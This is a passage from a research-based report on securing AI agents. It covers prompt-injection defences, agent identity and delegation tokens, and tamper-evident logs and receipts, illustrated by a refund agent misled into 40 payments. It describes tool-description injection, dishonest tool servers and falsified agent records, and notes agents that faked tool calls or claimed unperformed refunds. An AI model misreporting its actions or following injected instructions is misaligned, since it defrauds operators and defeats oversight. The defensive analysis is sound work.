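The agent needs both the retailer's order database, which contains customers' names and purchases, and the address tool, which belongs to an outside firm. Both calls would be on the approved list, but the agent could copy a customer's purchase history into an address query, giving the firm data it has no right to see. To block that query, the checking software would need to know where the text in it came from.

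CaMeL, a design from 2025, works out from the user's request which steps the agent should take and how data should move between them, according to Surapani and colleagues. An interpreter then carries out those steps, so text that arrives later can't add new ones. CaMeL also labels each tool's reply, based mainly on which tool sent it and what the call contained, and blocks the reply from reaching tools that aren't cleared for that label.

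For a refund, CaMeL might plan to find the order, check the address and pay the account on the order. If the address tool's reply contained a different account number, the plan would not pass that number to the payment tool. But the instruction in the refund case was in the tool's description, which the model probably has to read before it plans, so the plan might have used the wrong account. The labels could still have blocked the payment if the retailer had required account numbers to come from the order database.

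A related design, FIDES, labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* describes how a local tool server usually runs as one process for the agent's whole session and receives the inputs of every call. This could cause problems for both designs, because a dishonest server could save confidential data from one call and include it in its reply to another. Since the labels depend mainly on the current call, that reply might pass as harmless.

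Surapani and colleagues classify the evidence for data-flow designs as coming from tested prototypes, at most within a single organisation. Research teams often use benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which combines ordinary tasks with malicious tool replies. Surapani and colleagues object that success rates on these benchmarks give too little information about how much damage a successful attack could do. For example, a design could block most attacks but still allow those that transfer money.

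They also found no design that limits how much an agent may learn in total for a given task. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts might combine them to infer a relationship that no single source reveals. This would be intrusive even though each look-up would be legitimate.

### What tight limits cost

Strict limits also block legitimate work. A customer who has closed the account they used to buy a coat may ask for the refund to go to a new one. The retailer's rule would block that refund, because software can't easily distinguish this request from a thief's. Data-flow designs have a similar drawback, since an agent that fixes its plan in advance is less able to respond to what it reads.

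A person can decide the difficult cases, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. Surapani and colleagues argue that a question such as "Allow this action?" is of little use because it leaves out what the agent is about to do and why. A better question for the refund agent would be "Pay €120 to an account that did not pay for this order? The number came from the address tool." The person should also be able to correct the account number, not just accept or refuse.

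Surapani and colleagues suggest letting agents read low-risk data freely but requiring a person to approve every payment. Approving every payment would be slow for an online shop, so the retailer set its approval threshold at €200, but all forty refunds were below it. If the retailer had also required approval for any second refund to the same account, the agent would have lost €120 before someone looked, instead of €4,800.

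Reviewing changed descriptions also takes time. Bharti counted about two description changes a day for every 1,000 registry entries, including repeated changes to the same entry. If tool descriptions changed as often as these registry summaries, a retailer with three tools would review about one change every five months, and an operator with 1,000 tools would review about 61 a month. The real numbers could be higher because the descriptions on the servers may change more often than the summaries.

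Large catalogues of tools cause problems even when nobody is malicious. Tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when it has all of them, which Microsoft calls tool-space interference. For example, an agent that can reach GitHub, a service for storing code, through a browser, a command line and an MCP server must choose among the three at every step. A change it makes through one may not show up in the others.

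Most servers in Microsoft's survey offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256. Microsoft cites research in which large sets of tools reduced some models' performance by up to 85%, though it expects the effect to be smaller in newer models. Tool outputs can also be too long for a model to handle. Half of the tools Microsoft tested returned no more than 98 tokens on average, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5 could process at once.

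MCP replies have a marker for errors, but tools also often failed without setting it. Microsoft used GPT-4.1 to judge the 5,983 replies it had collected that did not set the marker, and GPT-4.1 found that 3,536 of them described an error in their text. An operator that logged only the marker would have recorded these failed calls as successes.

Removing tools from a long list may therefore improve the agent's work as well as its security. Microsoft quotes OpenAI's advice to give a model fewer than 20 tools at a time, well below the 128 that OpenAI allowed. The operator could keep a larger catalogue but show the agent only the tools for its current task, which would also leave an attacker fewer tools to misuse.

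## How can an action be traced to the person who authorised it?

The payment provider in the refund case recorded 40 transfers under the retailer's credentials. Its record would have been identical if the manager, or a thief with the password, had logged in and entered the same transfers by hand. Limits on tools restrict what can be done with those credentials, but they don't show who used them.

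Many organisations have this problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents identities of their own. Another 45.6% have them use shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, and the rest let them use an employee's login.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. Because people also use that account, the gateway's record can't show whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email.

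### What an agent's identifier may carry

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which does this with existing standards. Each agent has exactly one identifier, which looks like a web address. The refund agent's might be `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent`, where `retailer.example` names the organisation that vouches for the agent and `refund-agent` names the agent. The format comes from SPIFFE, an established system for identifying software.

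Anyone can copy a name, so the agent also needs a credential that ties its identifier to a private key. The credential must have an expiry time, and it may carry other facts, such as attestation evidence or details of the machine. The service that issues credentials can check an attestation report first and refuse an agent whose software has changed. If credentials last only an hour, the service can repeat that check every hour. An API key, by contrast, identifies nobody, usually stays valid for a long time and works for anyone who has a copy. Under AIMS, the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because hidden instructions could make it reveal them.

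An identifier is useful only if everyone knows what it identifies. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running copy of the program, and the authority someone has delegated to it. A large retailer might run a thousand copies of one refund agent. If they all share an identifier, the payment provider knows that the refund agent called but not which copy did. Even a separate identifier for each copy does not show who authorised the payment.

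### From the manager to a sub-agent

OAuth can supply the missing name of the person who authorised an action, but most MCP servers in Padilla's scan lacked this access standard. An authorization server issues the agent a token, typically a short signed statement of what the agent may do and for whom. The agent shows the token to the tool, so it never needs the person's password.

In the refund case, a customer can ask for a refund but can't authorise anyone to spend the retailer's money. That authority comes from the manager. Suppose the retailer now uses OAuth, and its agent starts a sub-agent to make payments. The delegation could work like this:

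1. The manager signs in to the retailer's authorization server and approves refunds below €200, payable only to the account that paid for the order.
2. The refund agent proves its own identity to the server and collects a token that names both the manager and the agent.
3. A customer returns a €120 coat. The agent asks the server to exchange its token for a narrower one that lets the sub-agent make this one refund within five minutes.
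4. The sub-agent sends the payment order with its token. The payment provider checks the server's signature and the expiry time, then compares the order with the permission.

The two tokens might contain these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Refund agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Server that issued the token | Retailer's server | Retailer's server |
| `sub` | Person whose authority the software is using | Manager | Manager |
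| `client_id` | Software that may use the token | Refund agent | Payment sub-agent |
| `aud` | Service that should accept it | Payment provider | Payment provider |
| `authorization_details` | What it permits | Refunds below €200, to the account that paid | €120 to the account that paid for order 4471 |
| `exp` | Expiry time | 18:00 | 10:05 |
| `jti` | The token's own number | T-100 | T-101 |

The permissions at each step must be a subset of those before it. If M is what the manager approved, A is what the agent may do and S is what the sub-agent may do, then:

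S ⊆ A ⊆ M

If every server enforces this rule, no sub-agent can gain a permission that the manager never gave, however many agents there are in between. But the rule doesn't limit what the sub-agents can do in total. Suppose the agent may pay out €1,000 a day and gives each of ten sub-agents the same allowance. Together they could pay out €10,000 a day, even though each allowance obeys the rule. To prevent this, the server would need to keep one running total for all of them.

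Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue more broadly in *Who Governs the Machine?* that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome nobody approved. The forty refunds were an example, because each was within the €200 limit.

The sub-agent's token also contains no reference to the refund agent. To find out which agent started the sub-agent, an investigator would need the authorization server's record of issuing T-101 in exchange for T-100.

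### When a company in the middle reissues the token

If the payment provider is a broker that passes orders to a bank, it could forward the token it received. But a thief who stole the token from either company might then be able to reuse it, so Kasselman and colleagues advise that tools not forward tokens.

The broker could instead issue a new token in its own name. That token would omit the manager, the agent and the number T-101, so the bank would see only the broker. It would also lack the retailer's signature, so nothing in it would show whether the broker had changed €120 to €1,200. An investigator who started at the bank would need the broker's records to trace the action any further.

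OAuth token exchange is a better way to replace a token. The broker gives the old token to an authorization server and requests a new one for the bank. The server can keep the manager's name in the new token and narrow the permission. But the bank sees only that server's signature, so it still has to trust that the server copied the details correctly.

Inside a single company, a transaction token reduces the risk further. It applies to one transaction and fixes details such as the amount, so someone who finds it in a log can't use it for a larger payment. It doesn't work as an ordinary access token, but a service may exchange it for an access token to call another company's service.

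The retailer's server and the bank's may also have no reason to trust each other. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose a solution for companies that already rely on the same identity provider, the service that signs people in to many applications with one account. Engineers call the proposal ID-JAG. In its main example, a company called Acme uses a wiki from one supplier and a chat service from another:

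1. An employee signs in to the wiki through Acme's identity provider.
2. The wiki asks the identity provider for a grant addressed to the chat service's authorization server. The grant names the employee, the wiki and the access it wants, such as reading chat messages.
3. The wiki presents the grant. The chat service's server checks it, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
4. The wiki uses the access token to read the messages.

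Connections between two applications normally bypass the identity provider. With ID-JAG, the provider has to issue a grant for each connection, so it could keep a central record of them. If the chat service needs data from a third company, it can't reuse that grant, but the identity provider that the third company trusts may issue a new one.

However, an ID-JAG can name an employee who never approved the access it grants. The employee doesn't approve anything at the chat service, and the identity provider may accept a stored refresh token instead of a new sign-in. The grant therefore shows that Acme's identity provider allowed the wiki to act for the employee, who may not have known about the request.

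ID-JAG also lacks a rule for naming an agent separately from the application that runs it. The format has an optional field, `act`, for whoever is acting on the person's behalf, but the draft doesn't define how to fill it in or check it. Parecki and colleagues warn that without such a rule, software could combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's token and overstate what the agent may do. They leave the rule to later documents.

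### The state of the standards

OAuth token exchange is a published internet specification, but the other proposals are still changing. The current ID-JAG draft dates from 21 May 2026 and expires on 22 November unless it is renewed. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' AIMS draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026, but AIMS is not yet a standard.

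Supporters of AIMS think most of the necessary parts exist. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from people behind the draft, says "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that closing the gaps will take basic research as well as more engineering. They say OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no established way to verify a chain of several steps.

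The supporters are right when the retailer's own agent deals with one payment provider, because existing OAuth tokens can name both the manager and the agent. Otsuka and colleagues have the better argument when agents from several companies pass work to one another, because a bank at the end of the chain still has no standard way to check everyone before it.

AIMS also leaves open how to turn an instruction in ordinary language into a list of permissions.

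NIST is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents in 2026. It has published a concept paper with five focus areas, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, the paper offered no implementation guidance as of late April. Kurtz and Krawiecka see the project as a sign that authoritative US standards are coming. For now, an operator can't use the concept paper as a specification for building a system or testing a supplier's.

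### A mandate that lawyers could recognise

A token specifies what an agent may do in a form that software can check. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a permission that lawyers could also recognise. He models it on the mandate in Italian civil law, a contract under which one person acts in another's name and on their behalf. Whether a court would treat a software mandate that way is a separate question, and Racioppi calls his reading "an alignment claim, not settled doctrine".

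The person or organisation that authorises an agent (the principal) signs a mandate, a file that names the agent, its permitted tools, the conditions and the period of validity. For each tool, the mandate can limit the values the agent may enter, set a quota, and say whether a person must confirm each call. The agent may pass on part of its authority only if the mandate allows it. A mandate issued this way can't add permissions, drop conditions, last longer than the original or remove a requirement for confirmation.

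A gateway checks each tool call against the whole chain of mandates, including every signature. This avoids the problem with the broker, because the gateway can read the manager's original mandate instead of relying on another company's summary. If the call fits, the gateway lets it through or asks a person to confirm it, as the mandate requires. Otherwise, it refuses the call. The gateway doesn't use a language model to decide, so hidden text that misleads the agent can't change how the gateway checks the call.

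The retailer's most useful rule is hard to express in this system. A mandate can require an amount to be within a range or an account number to equal a fixed value, but none of its permitted comparisons can check which account paid for an order. The retailer would apparently need to issue a separate mandate for each refund, specifying the account number. A quota would be easier. With a limit of €1,000 a day, the gateway would have allowed eight refunds, worth €960, and refused the ninth.

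Racioppi, who works at the Italian company Hyperlabs, reports no test results because Mandato is still under construction. He sets out what he plans to measure:

- In 95% of automatic decisions, the gateway should add no more than 5% to the typical time a tool takes.
- Every call that reaches a tool should have a log entry, even if parts of the system fail and restart.
- He will time an independent check of a log with a million entries.
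- In trials, he will record how long people take to confirm a call and how often they abandon the request.
- He will count how many of the permissions that users need can't be written in the mandate format.

These are sensible tests, especially the last, since operators might grant broad permissions if the format can't express their rules. But Racioppi hasn't published results yet, so Mandato is a detailed design with no evidence of how well it works.

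### Withdrawing authority from several companies

Suppose the manager leaves the retailer at noon, and the retailer closes the manager's account. Other companies may still accept tokens issued that morning. In examples from the ID-JAG draft, the grant is valid for 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), but an access token obtained with it lasts for 24 hours. An agent that pays one refund a minute could make 1,440 payments with a 24-hour token, compared with five with a five-minute token.

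Short token lifetimes are therefore the simplest protection, because they work even if nobody tells the other companies that the manager has left. However, the agent must keep renewing its tokens, so an outage at the authorization server soon stops its work. The payment provider can instead ask the server before each payment whether the token is still valid. Withdrawal then takes effect almost immediately, but the provider depends on the retailer's server for every payment.

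Companies can also notify one another of events such as a closed account or a suspected theft. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework as the standard format for these notices. Once a company receives one, AIMS requires it to stop accepting the affected tokens "without undue delay", though the draft sets no time limit. Companies don't have to subscribe to the notices, so if the retailer wants to withdraw authority quickly, it should make subscription a condition of its contract with the payment provider.

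In Mandato, the principal withdraws a mandate by signing a notice that names it. The gateway refuses calls if its list of withdrawn mandates is too old. This is safer than assuming that nothing has changed, but it means a network fault can block legitimate refunds. Racioppi designed this for a single authority and hasn't worked out how to spread withdrawals between organisations. No method of withdrawal can reverse a payment that has already gone through, so the retailer would have to recover the money some other way.

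### Joining the records with a trace number

Even if every company records its own part of a refund, an investigator still has to work out which entries belong together. MCP has no sessions to link the entries, and the companies may use different names for the same person or program. In ID-JAG, for example, the wiki may have one identifier at Acme's identity provider and another at the chat service.

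A trace number links the records that different companies keep of the same request. When a customer requests a refund, the harness creates a random number and sends it with the order look-up, the address query and the payment order, and each company stores it. In the refund case, the investigator could have started from one transfer and used its trace number to find the address query that came just before it. Comparing the account number in the address firm's reply with the one in the payment order would have pointed to the address tool. The investigator could also have used the payment provider's records to identify the two trace numbers missing from the retailer's log.

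Zhao and colleagues use a trace number, `tx-19`, to connect three records of one email. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent recorded the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway recorded its delivery at 10:02:15. All three records had the same recipient and attachment hash. For another email, `tx-31`, the agent's log had no trace number, and the firm had lost the authorization server's log for that hour. Zhao and colleagues don't conclude whether anyone authorised it, because a missing approval record doesn't prove that nobody approved it.

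AIMS requires the log of each authorization decision to include a trace number, the agent, the person, the tool, the requested action and the time. This minimum omits the values that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email or the account for a refund. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding them. A log that met the current minimum could connect all forty refunds to the manager without showing that they went to the same account.

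A trace number is only a label, and a dishonest company could attach the wrong one to an entry. Putting the number in a signed token makes this easier to detect. The number also creates a privacy risk if companies use it to combine what they know about a customer. A new random number for each refund limits that risk, because the address firm can't use it to link today's refund with last month's.

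### Permission and intention

A valid authorisation shows that someone gave permission, but not that they wanted this particular action. If the manager had approved refunds below €200 without limiting which account could receive them, all forty payments would have had valid tokens. The records would have linked each payment to the manager, even though the manager never meant to send money to a stranger.

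In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the mismatch might be reversed. A user confirms an email in the agent's chat window, but the authorization server has no record of a grant. The email breaks the firm's policy, although the user may well have wanted to send it. Under AIMS, such confirmations likewise don't count as authorisation by themselves, because the agent's own software displays the question and records the answer. The authorization server should obtain the approval, for instance by sending a request to the person's phone.

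An approval is better evidence of what the manager intended when it covers the exact action. If the manager approves "€120 to the account ending 4417", an investigator knows which payment was approved. But the record can't show whether the manager read the request before tapping the button. Otsuka and colleagues also doubt that approvals by phone can keep up with how fast agents act.

Zhao and colleagues suggest letting a person approve a defined batch at once. For the retailer, this might work better than forty separate requests, because a manager who read the list would see the same account number forty times.

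The objection is correct, but authorisation records are still useful. The payment provider could use them to confirm that the agent had permission to pay, and the retailer could use them to find which approval to withdraw or rewrite. They become misleading when someone assumes that the person named in the `sub` field is at fault. The field would name the manager on forty payments whose destination came from another company's tool, which makes the manager even more likely to become a moral crumple zone. Before blaming the manager, an investigator should find out what the approval screen displayed and whether it included the account number.

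## How can a record of the agent's actions be trusted?

A trace number connects the records that several companies keep of one refund, but an investigator still has to decide which records to believe. The agent's own log usually has the most detail, but it is also the least independent, because the operator stores the log and runs the harness that writes it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. The other 13 keep no such log.

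Logs can have gaps even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model, though each record looks complete. The rejected calls never ran, so the missing information is more about what the model attempted than what it did.

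Readers can't reliably tell whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records by removing, editing or adding something. Of the three language models they tested, the one best at telling altered records from untouched ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human volunteers in groups of three, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the alterations. The same models correctly identified the fault that the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, so an ordinary log is useful for debugging even though its reader can't reliably tell whether it is true.

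### Chaining the entries

A hash chain makes later edits visible. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's content and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose the retailer's log has one entry per refund and someone changes the account number in entry 17. The content no longer matches h(17), and correcting h(17) breaks the link to entry 18. Anyone with the file can recompute the chain and find the break without a secret key.

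*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions outside the machine they run on, also numbers the entries. Its checking program can distinguish a missing number from a broken link or changed content. The hashes cover a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted content itself, so the operator can delete a customer's personal data without breaking the chain.

However, whoever holds the chain can rebuild it. An employee at the retailer could delete two of the 40 entries, renumber the rest and recompute every hash from the first deletion onwards, leaving a valid chain of 38 refunds. Signing the entries wouldn't prevent this if the retailer holds the signing key, because the employee could sign the new chain too.

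A hash chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made aider falsify its record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades a record's integrity on a scale from 0 (no protection) through 1 (append-only) and 2 (hash-chained) to 3 (signed). The scale is useful for describing protection against later changes, but a false record can reach level 3 if its author signs it.

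### Giving the latest hash to a witness

If an outside party had a copy of the chain's latest hash, the retailer could no longer rebuild the chain unnoticed. This witness periodically stores the number of entries and the hash of the last one. If it stored "40" and h(40) at six o'clock, the retailer couldn't delete two refunds from those 40 entries that night and still produce a matching chain. The witness doesn't need to see customer data.

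If the employee deletes the two entries at half past five, the witness stores "38" at six, and that number later helps to confirm the shortened log. More frequent checks leave less time to delete entries unnoticed, but no witness can detect that an entry is missing if the harness never wrote it.

Help Net Security points out that a witness run by the operator proves the record's integrity to the operator but proves nothing to its customers. The article covers halo-record, Brian Kuan's logging package, which runs inside the agent and chains records of its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. The package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw values. It finds personal data by matching known patterns, so it may miss data in an unfamiliar format. Kuan says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

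### Proving that one record is among 100,000

Checking one entry in a hash chain means recomputing every later link, so an investigator interested in a single refund might need tens of thousands of entries about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs and repeats the process until only one hash remains, called the root. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d:

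root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third record is in the tree, the log's operator supplies the record, d and H(a, b). The investigator hashes the record to get c, computes H(c, d) and then the root, and compares the result with the published root. The other three records stay private.

Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so 100,000 records take 17 rounds to reach the root, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The proof therefore needs about 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 544 bytes.

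A transparency log is a public log built on such a tree. Browsers rely on these logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The operator can prove that the tree behind a new root keeps all the old records and only adds to them. The operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent witnesses co-sign each root after checking that it extends the previous one. The operator would then need the witnesses' help to maintain two versions of the log.

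An Internet Engineering Task Force working group called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is standardising how companies submit signed statements to a transparency log and prove that the log accepted them. Its drafts call that proof a "receipt", although in discussions of agents the word usually means a signed record of an action. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) found in May 2026 that most of the group's drafts dealt with supply chains and none covered agents' tool calls. AgentROA, a separate proposal, would have the operator's gateway sign a record of each action and send it to a SCITT-compatible log.

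### An intact log can be incomplete

Hash chains, witnesses and Merkle trees protect only the entries that somebody submits. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the refund agent paid 38 refunds and logged them all. In the other, it paid 40 and logged only 38. The log, the signatures and the witness's numbers are identical in both, so nobody can determine which history happened by examining only those records.

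Auditors check separately that recorded events happened (occurrence) and that every event was recorded (completeness). They test completeness by starting from an outside source and looking for each event in the books. Zhao and colleagues apply this approach to claims that companies make about their agents. They call a claim auditable if four things are settled before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, which records are needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

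"Our refund agent is safe" fails this test. A better claim would be "Every refund the agent paid in March went to the account that paid for the order, under version 3 of the refund policy." The payment provider's records could supply the transfers, and the order database the original accounts. There are three possible verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted if one authenticated refund broke the policy, even if every other record is lost.
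- The claim is supported if the evidence covers every refund and each one followed the policy.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the investigator names the record that would have settled it.

It is therefore much easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than that it never did. Zhao and colleagues set three conditions for a supported verdict. First, evidence must show that no action is missing, and this evidence is usually a record the agent's operator doesn't write. Second, if the policy requires approval, an independent record must link the approval to the details that determine the action's effect. Third, completeness must be checked separately from signatures and hashes, which can't establish it even when they are valid.

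These conditions are necessary, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. The proofs assume that outside records are accurate and that the agent's operator may omit actions but never invents them. The second assumption is generous, since agents in the Hugging Face intrusion faked some of their tool calls. Zhao and colleagues made up their worked example and haven't tried the method on a deployed agent.

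### A second record outside the harness

Every harness has to contact the model and act on its surroundings, so another program can record both. Dai and colleagues built a ledger that stores every request to the model and every reply, along with the programs the agent starts and the files it changes. In their later tests, the harness had no access to the ledger and could reach the model only through the logging program.

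They then compared the two records in both directions. Anything in the ledger but not in the harness's record is an omission, and anything only in the harness's record is a fabrication or a change. This method caught all 28 falsified aider runs that had passed the hash-chain check.

In an early test by Dai and colleagues, their comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions agreed in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. That number fell to one only after the researchers had read the records and added more exceptions. In a later, stricter test, they fixed the comparison rules before 84 new runs. They found 64 of 66 alterations, and their check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

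In another test, a language model that had been given the rules tried to add false entries that would pass. It failed whenever it wrote new text, but succeeded all 35 times it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line correction stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

A harness might also give the model false information. Dai and colleagues built one that changed failed software tests to passes before the model saw the results, so the false results entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. The ledger's other half had recorded the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. A payment doesn't produce an exit code, so the retailer would need the payment provider's record instead.

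The ledger belongs to whoever operates the agent, which raises the same question of trust. For the 84 runs, the researchers compared the ledger with the model company's stored copies of all 708 model calls and found no differences. This is good outside evidence, but the stored copies would not exist under a no-logging contract. The tests also covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, run by one operator.

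### Who signs the receipt

A receipt is a signed record of one action. Its value depends on what the signer could observe and what the signer could gain by lying.

| Signer | What it can observe | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or its harness | Every call that it makes and the reply it receives | Any detail; it could also invent a call or leave one out |
| Operator's gateway | Calls that pass through it | The same, if the operator controls the gateway; calls by another route leave no receipt |
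| Tool provider | Calls that reach it and its own response | Whether it did the work; it could also deny receiving a call or invent one |
| Independent third party | Only what others send to it or through it | The content or time of what it saw; it usually can't check whether the tool did the work |

Receipts from the harness can help catch the model's mistakes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's runtime issues a receipt for each tool call. If the model claims that a search found five results but the receipt contains three, software can detect the mismatch. As Figuera points out, this gives no protection against a dishonest operator. Basu's system is meant for cases where the operator is honest but the model is unreliable.

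A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong statement. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by hashing together the agent's statement, the source it cites, the version of that source and the steps the agent took. This method detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempted swaps, such as moving a receipt from one run to another. Keeping a citation and a log separately caught only 18% of the attempts to move a receipt to a different claim.

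A valid receipt of this kind doesn't prove that the statement is true. When Hu and colleagues wrote 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their sources, a simple word-matching test accepted all of them. The design also relies on the recording program to log the run accurately.

### Receipts from a gateway

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the signing key in a separate program between the agent and its MCP tools. For each call, the program signs a receipt recording whether the tool succeeded, reported an error, rejected the request before acting or crashed partway through. In a test with ten calls for each outcome, all 40 receipts passed verification.

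If a crash interrupts a refund, the receipt shows that the agent sent the order and got no answer, but only the payment provider can say whether the money moved. Maxwell's system also can't detect a tool that falsely reports success, and it misses any call that bypasses the program.

The system can compare receipts with what the agent tells people. If the agent writes "your refund has been paid" but no receipt shows a successful payment, the system can stop the message. In 60 live tests, it caught 96% of unfounded claims but also flagged 38% of accurate or harmless messages.

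A gateway can help keep the record complete if it records each action before allowing it. In *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), one component holds the credentials for making changes, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from a separate recorder before it acts. If nothing else can make a payment, for example, every payment has an entry. Some entries may have no matching payment, because the payment could fail after the recorder has signed.

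Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, describe the record's completeness as an assumption about the deployment. A leaked password would break that assumption, and cryptography alone couldn't reveal that it had been broken. In their prototype, which ran on one machine, the checks and records raised the time for a single short task from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but raised the time for a batch of 50 parallel tasks by only 4.4%. The compressed record of a typical task was 1.1 kilobytes, excluding the tool replies needed to replay it.

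Nian and colleagues report similar results for Aegis, a checkpoint for tool calls (unrelated to the AEGIS monitor for supercomputers). It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible because a language model often takes seconds to respond. Aegis also signs and chains its records.

The test is part of a broader argument that a usable record must let a reader answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it followed policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. One missing field, such as the account number for a refund, can make a question impossible to answer, however many entries the log has.

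Their other two tests are weaker evidence. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, but it looked for security flaws, not missing records. They also tested a way to identify which agent wrote which passage after the logs are gone, using statistical patterns that the system adds to each agent's text. It attributed 82% to 87% of the word fragments correctly in ordinary tests. In a harder test without names, the figure was 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. This might help divide up a report that several agents wrote, but it couldn't recover the record of a refund that left no text.

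### Sello: a receipt from the tool provider

A gateway that the retailer controls gives an outsider little reason to believe the retailer. Figuera therefore proposes that the tool provider sign. A draft from 30 May 2026 describes his protocol, Sello, which publishes each receipt in encrypted form. For a refund, it would work like this:

1. The retailer's authorization server puts the retailer's public encryption key in the agent's token and signs the token. Anyone who replaced the key would invalidate the signature.
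2. The agent sends the payment order with the token. The payment provider checks the signature, then makes or refuses the payment.
3. The provider writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the order and the reply.
4. The provider encrypts the receipt so that only the retailer can read it, and signs the result with its own key.
5. The provider sends the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof that it is there. The provider can do this after answering the agent, so the refund doesn't have to wait.
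6. To investigate, the retailer hashes the token and asks the log for all receipts filed under that hash. It checks the log's proof and the provider's signature, then decrypts each receipt.

A thief who steals the provider's signing key could write receipts with false dates. Sello therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the log accepted the receipt.

Figuera measured the cryptographic work on an Apple M2 laptop. Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took about 0.28. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in roughly 32 seconds. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order, because it contains only hashes of the order and reply. The tests used a stand-in for the log on the same laptop, so the times don't include sending anything over a network.

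The hashes limit what a receipt can reveal. If the receipts had only the basic fields, the retailer couldn't read the account number for the two missing refunds. The payment provider would have to hand over the original orders, and the retailer could use the hashes to check that they were unchanged. The format allows extra fields, so the provider could include the amount and account from the start.

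The retailer must also keep its tokens, or at least their hashes, to find the receipts. If each refund used a new five-minute token, it would need all 40 tokens or hashes to find all 40 receipts. If the harness lost the tokens along with the two log entries, the retailer would need its authorization server's records to recover the tokens.

Figuera acknowledges several larger problems. An agent that uses no participating service leaves no receipts, so the log looks as if the agent had done nothing. A provider can also fail to issue a receipt, or collude with the operator to sign a false one. If a payment normally involves several companies, missing receipts from the others may expose the fraud, but Sello has no formal test for this.

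The log may withhold receipts. If it returns only 10 of 20, those 10 will still pass every check. An owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log or using several independent logs. The log could also sign a statement that its list is complete, but the first version of Sello doesn't provide this. Its reference log, Sigstore's Rekor, may not support searching by token hash without extra software.

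Sello's protection against duplicates could lead to an undercount in the refund case. A dishonest provider could sign the same event twice, so the owner counts receipts as one if they match in signer, token, action, input, output and time to the nearest second. All 40 refunds were for the same amount and went to the same account. If the agent sent two in the same second with the same token, they would count as one unless their inputs or outputs differed in some other way, such as by order number.

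Figuera compared Sello with seven other systems and concluded that the tool provider doesn't sign in any of them. This contradicts his own description of Signet, one of the seven, whose MCP servers have signed their responses with their own keys since version 0.4. The stronger claim for Sello is that it combines the provider's signature with encryption to the owner and a public log.

When Figuera published the draft, no service used Sello. Tool providers would bear the cost while the agents' owners got most of the benefit. He suggests that payment systems might settle only transactions with receipts, or that regulators might require them. Until something like that happens, receipts will probably come from gateways, which the operator can install without anyone else's agreement.

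### What MCP leaves open

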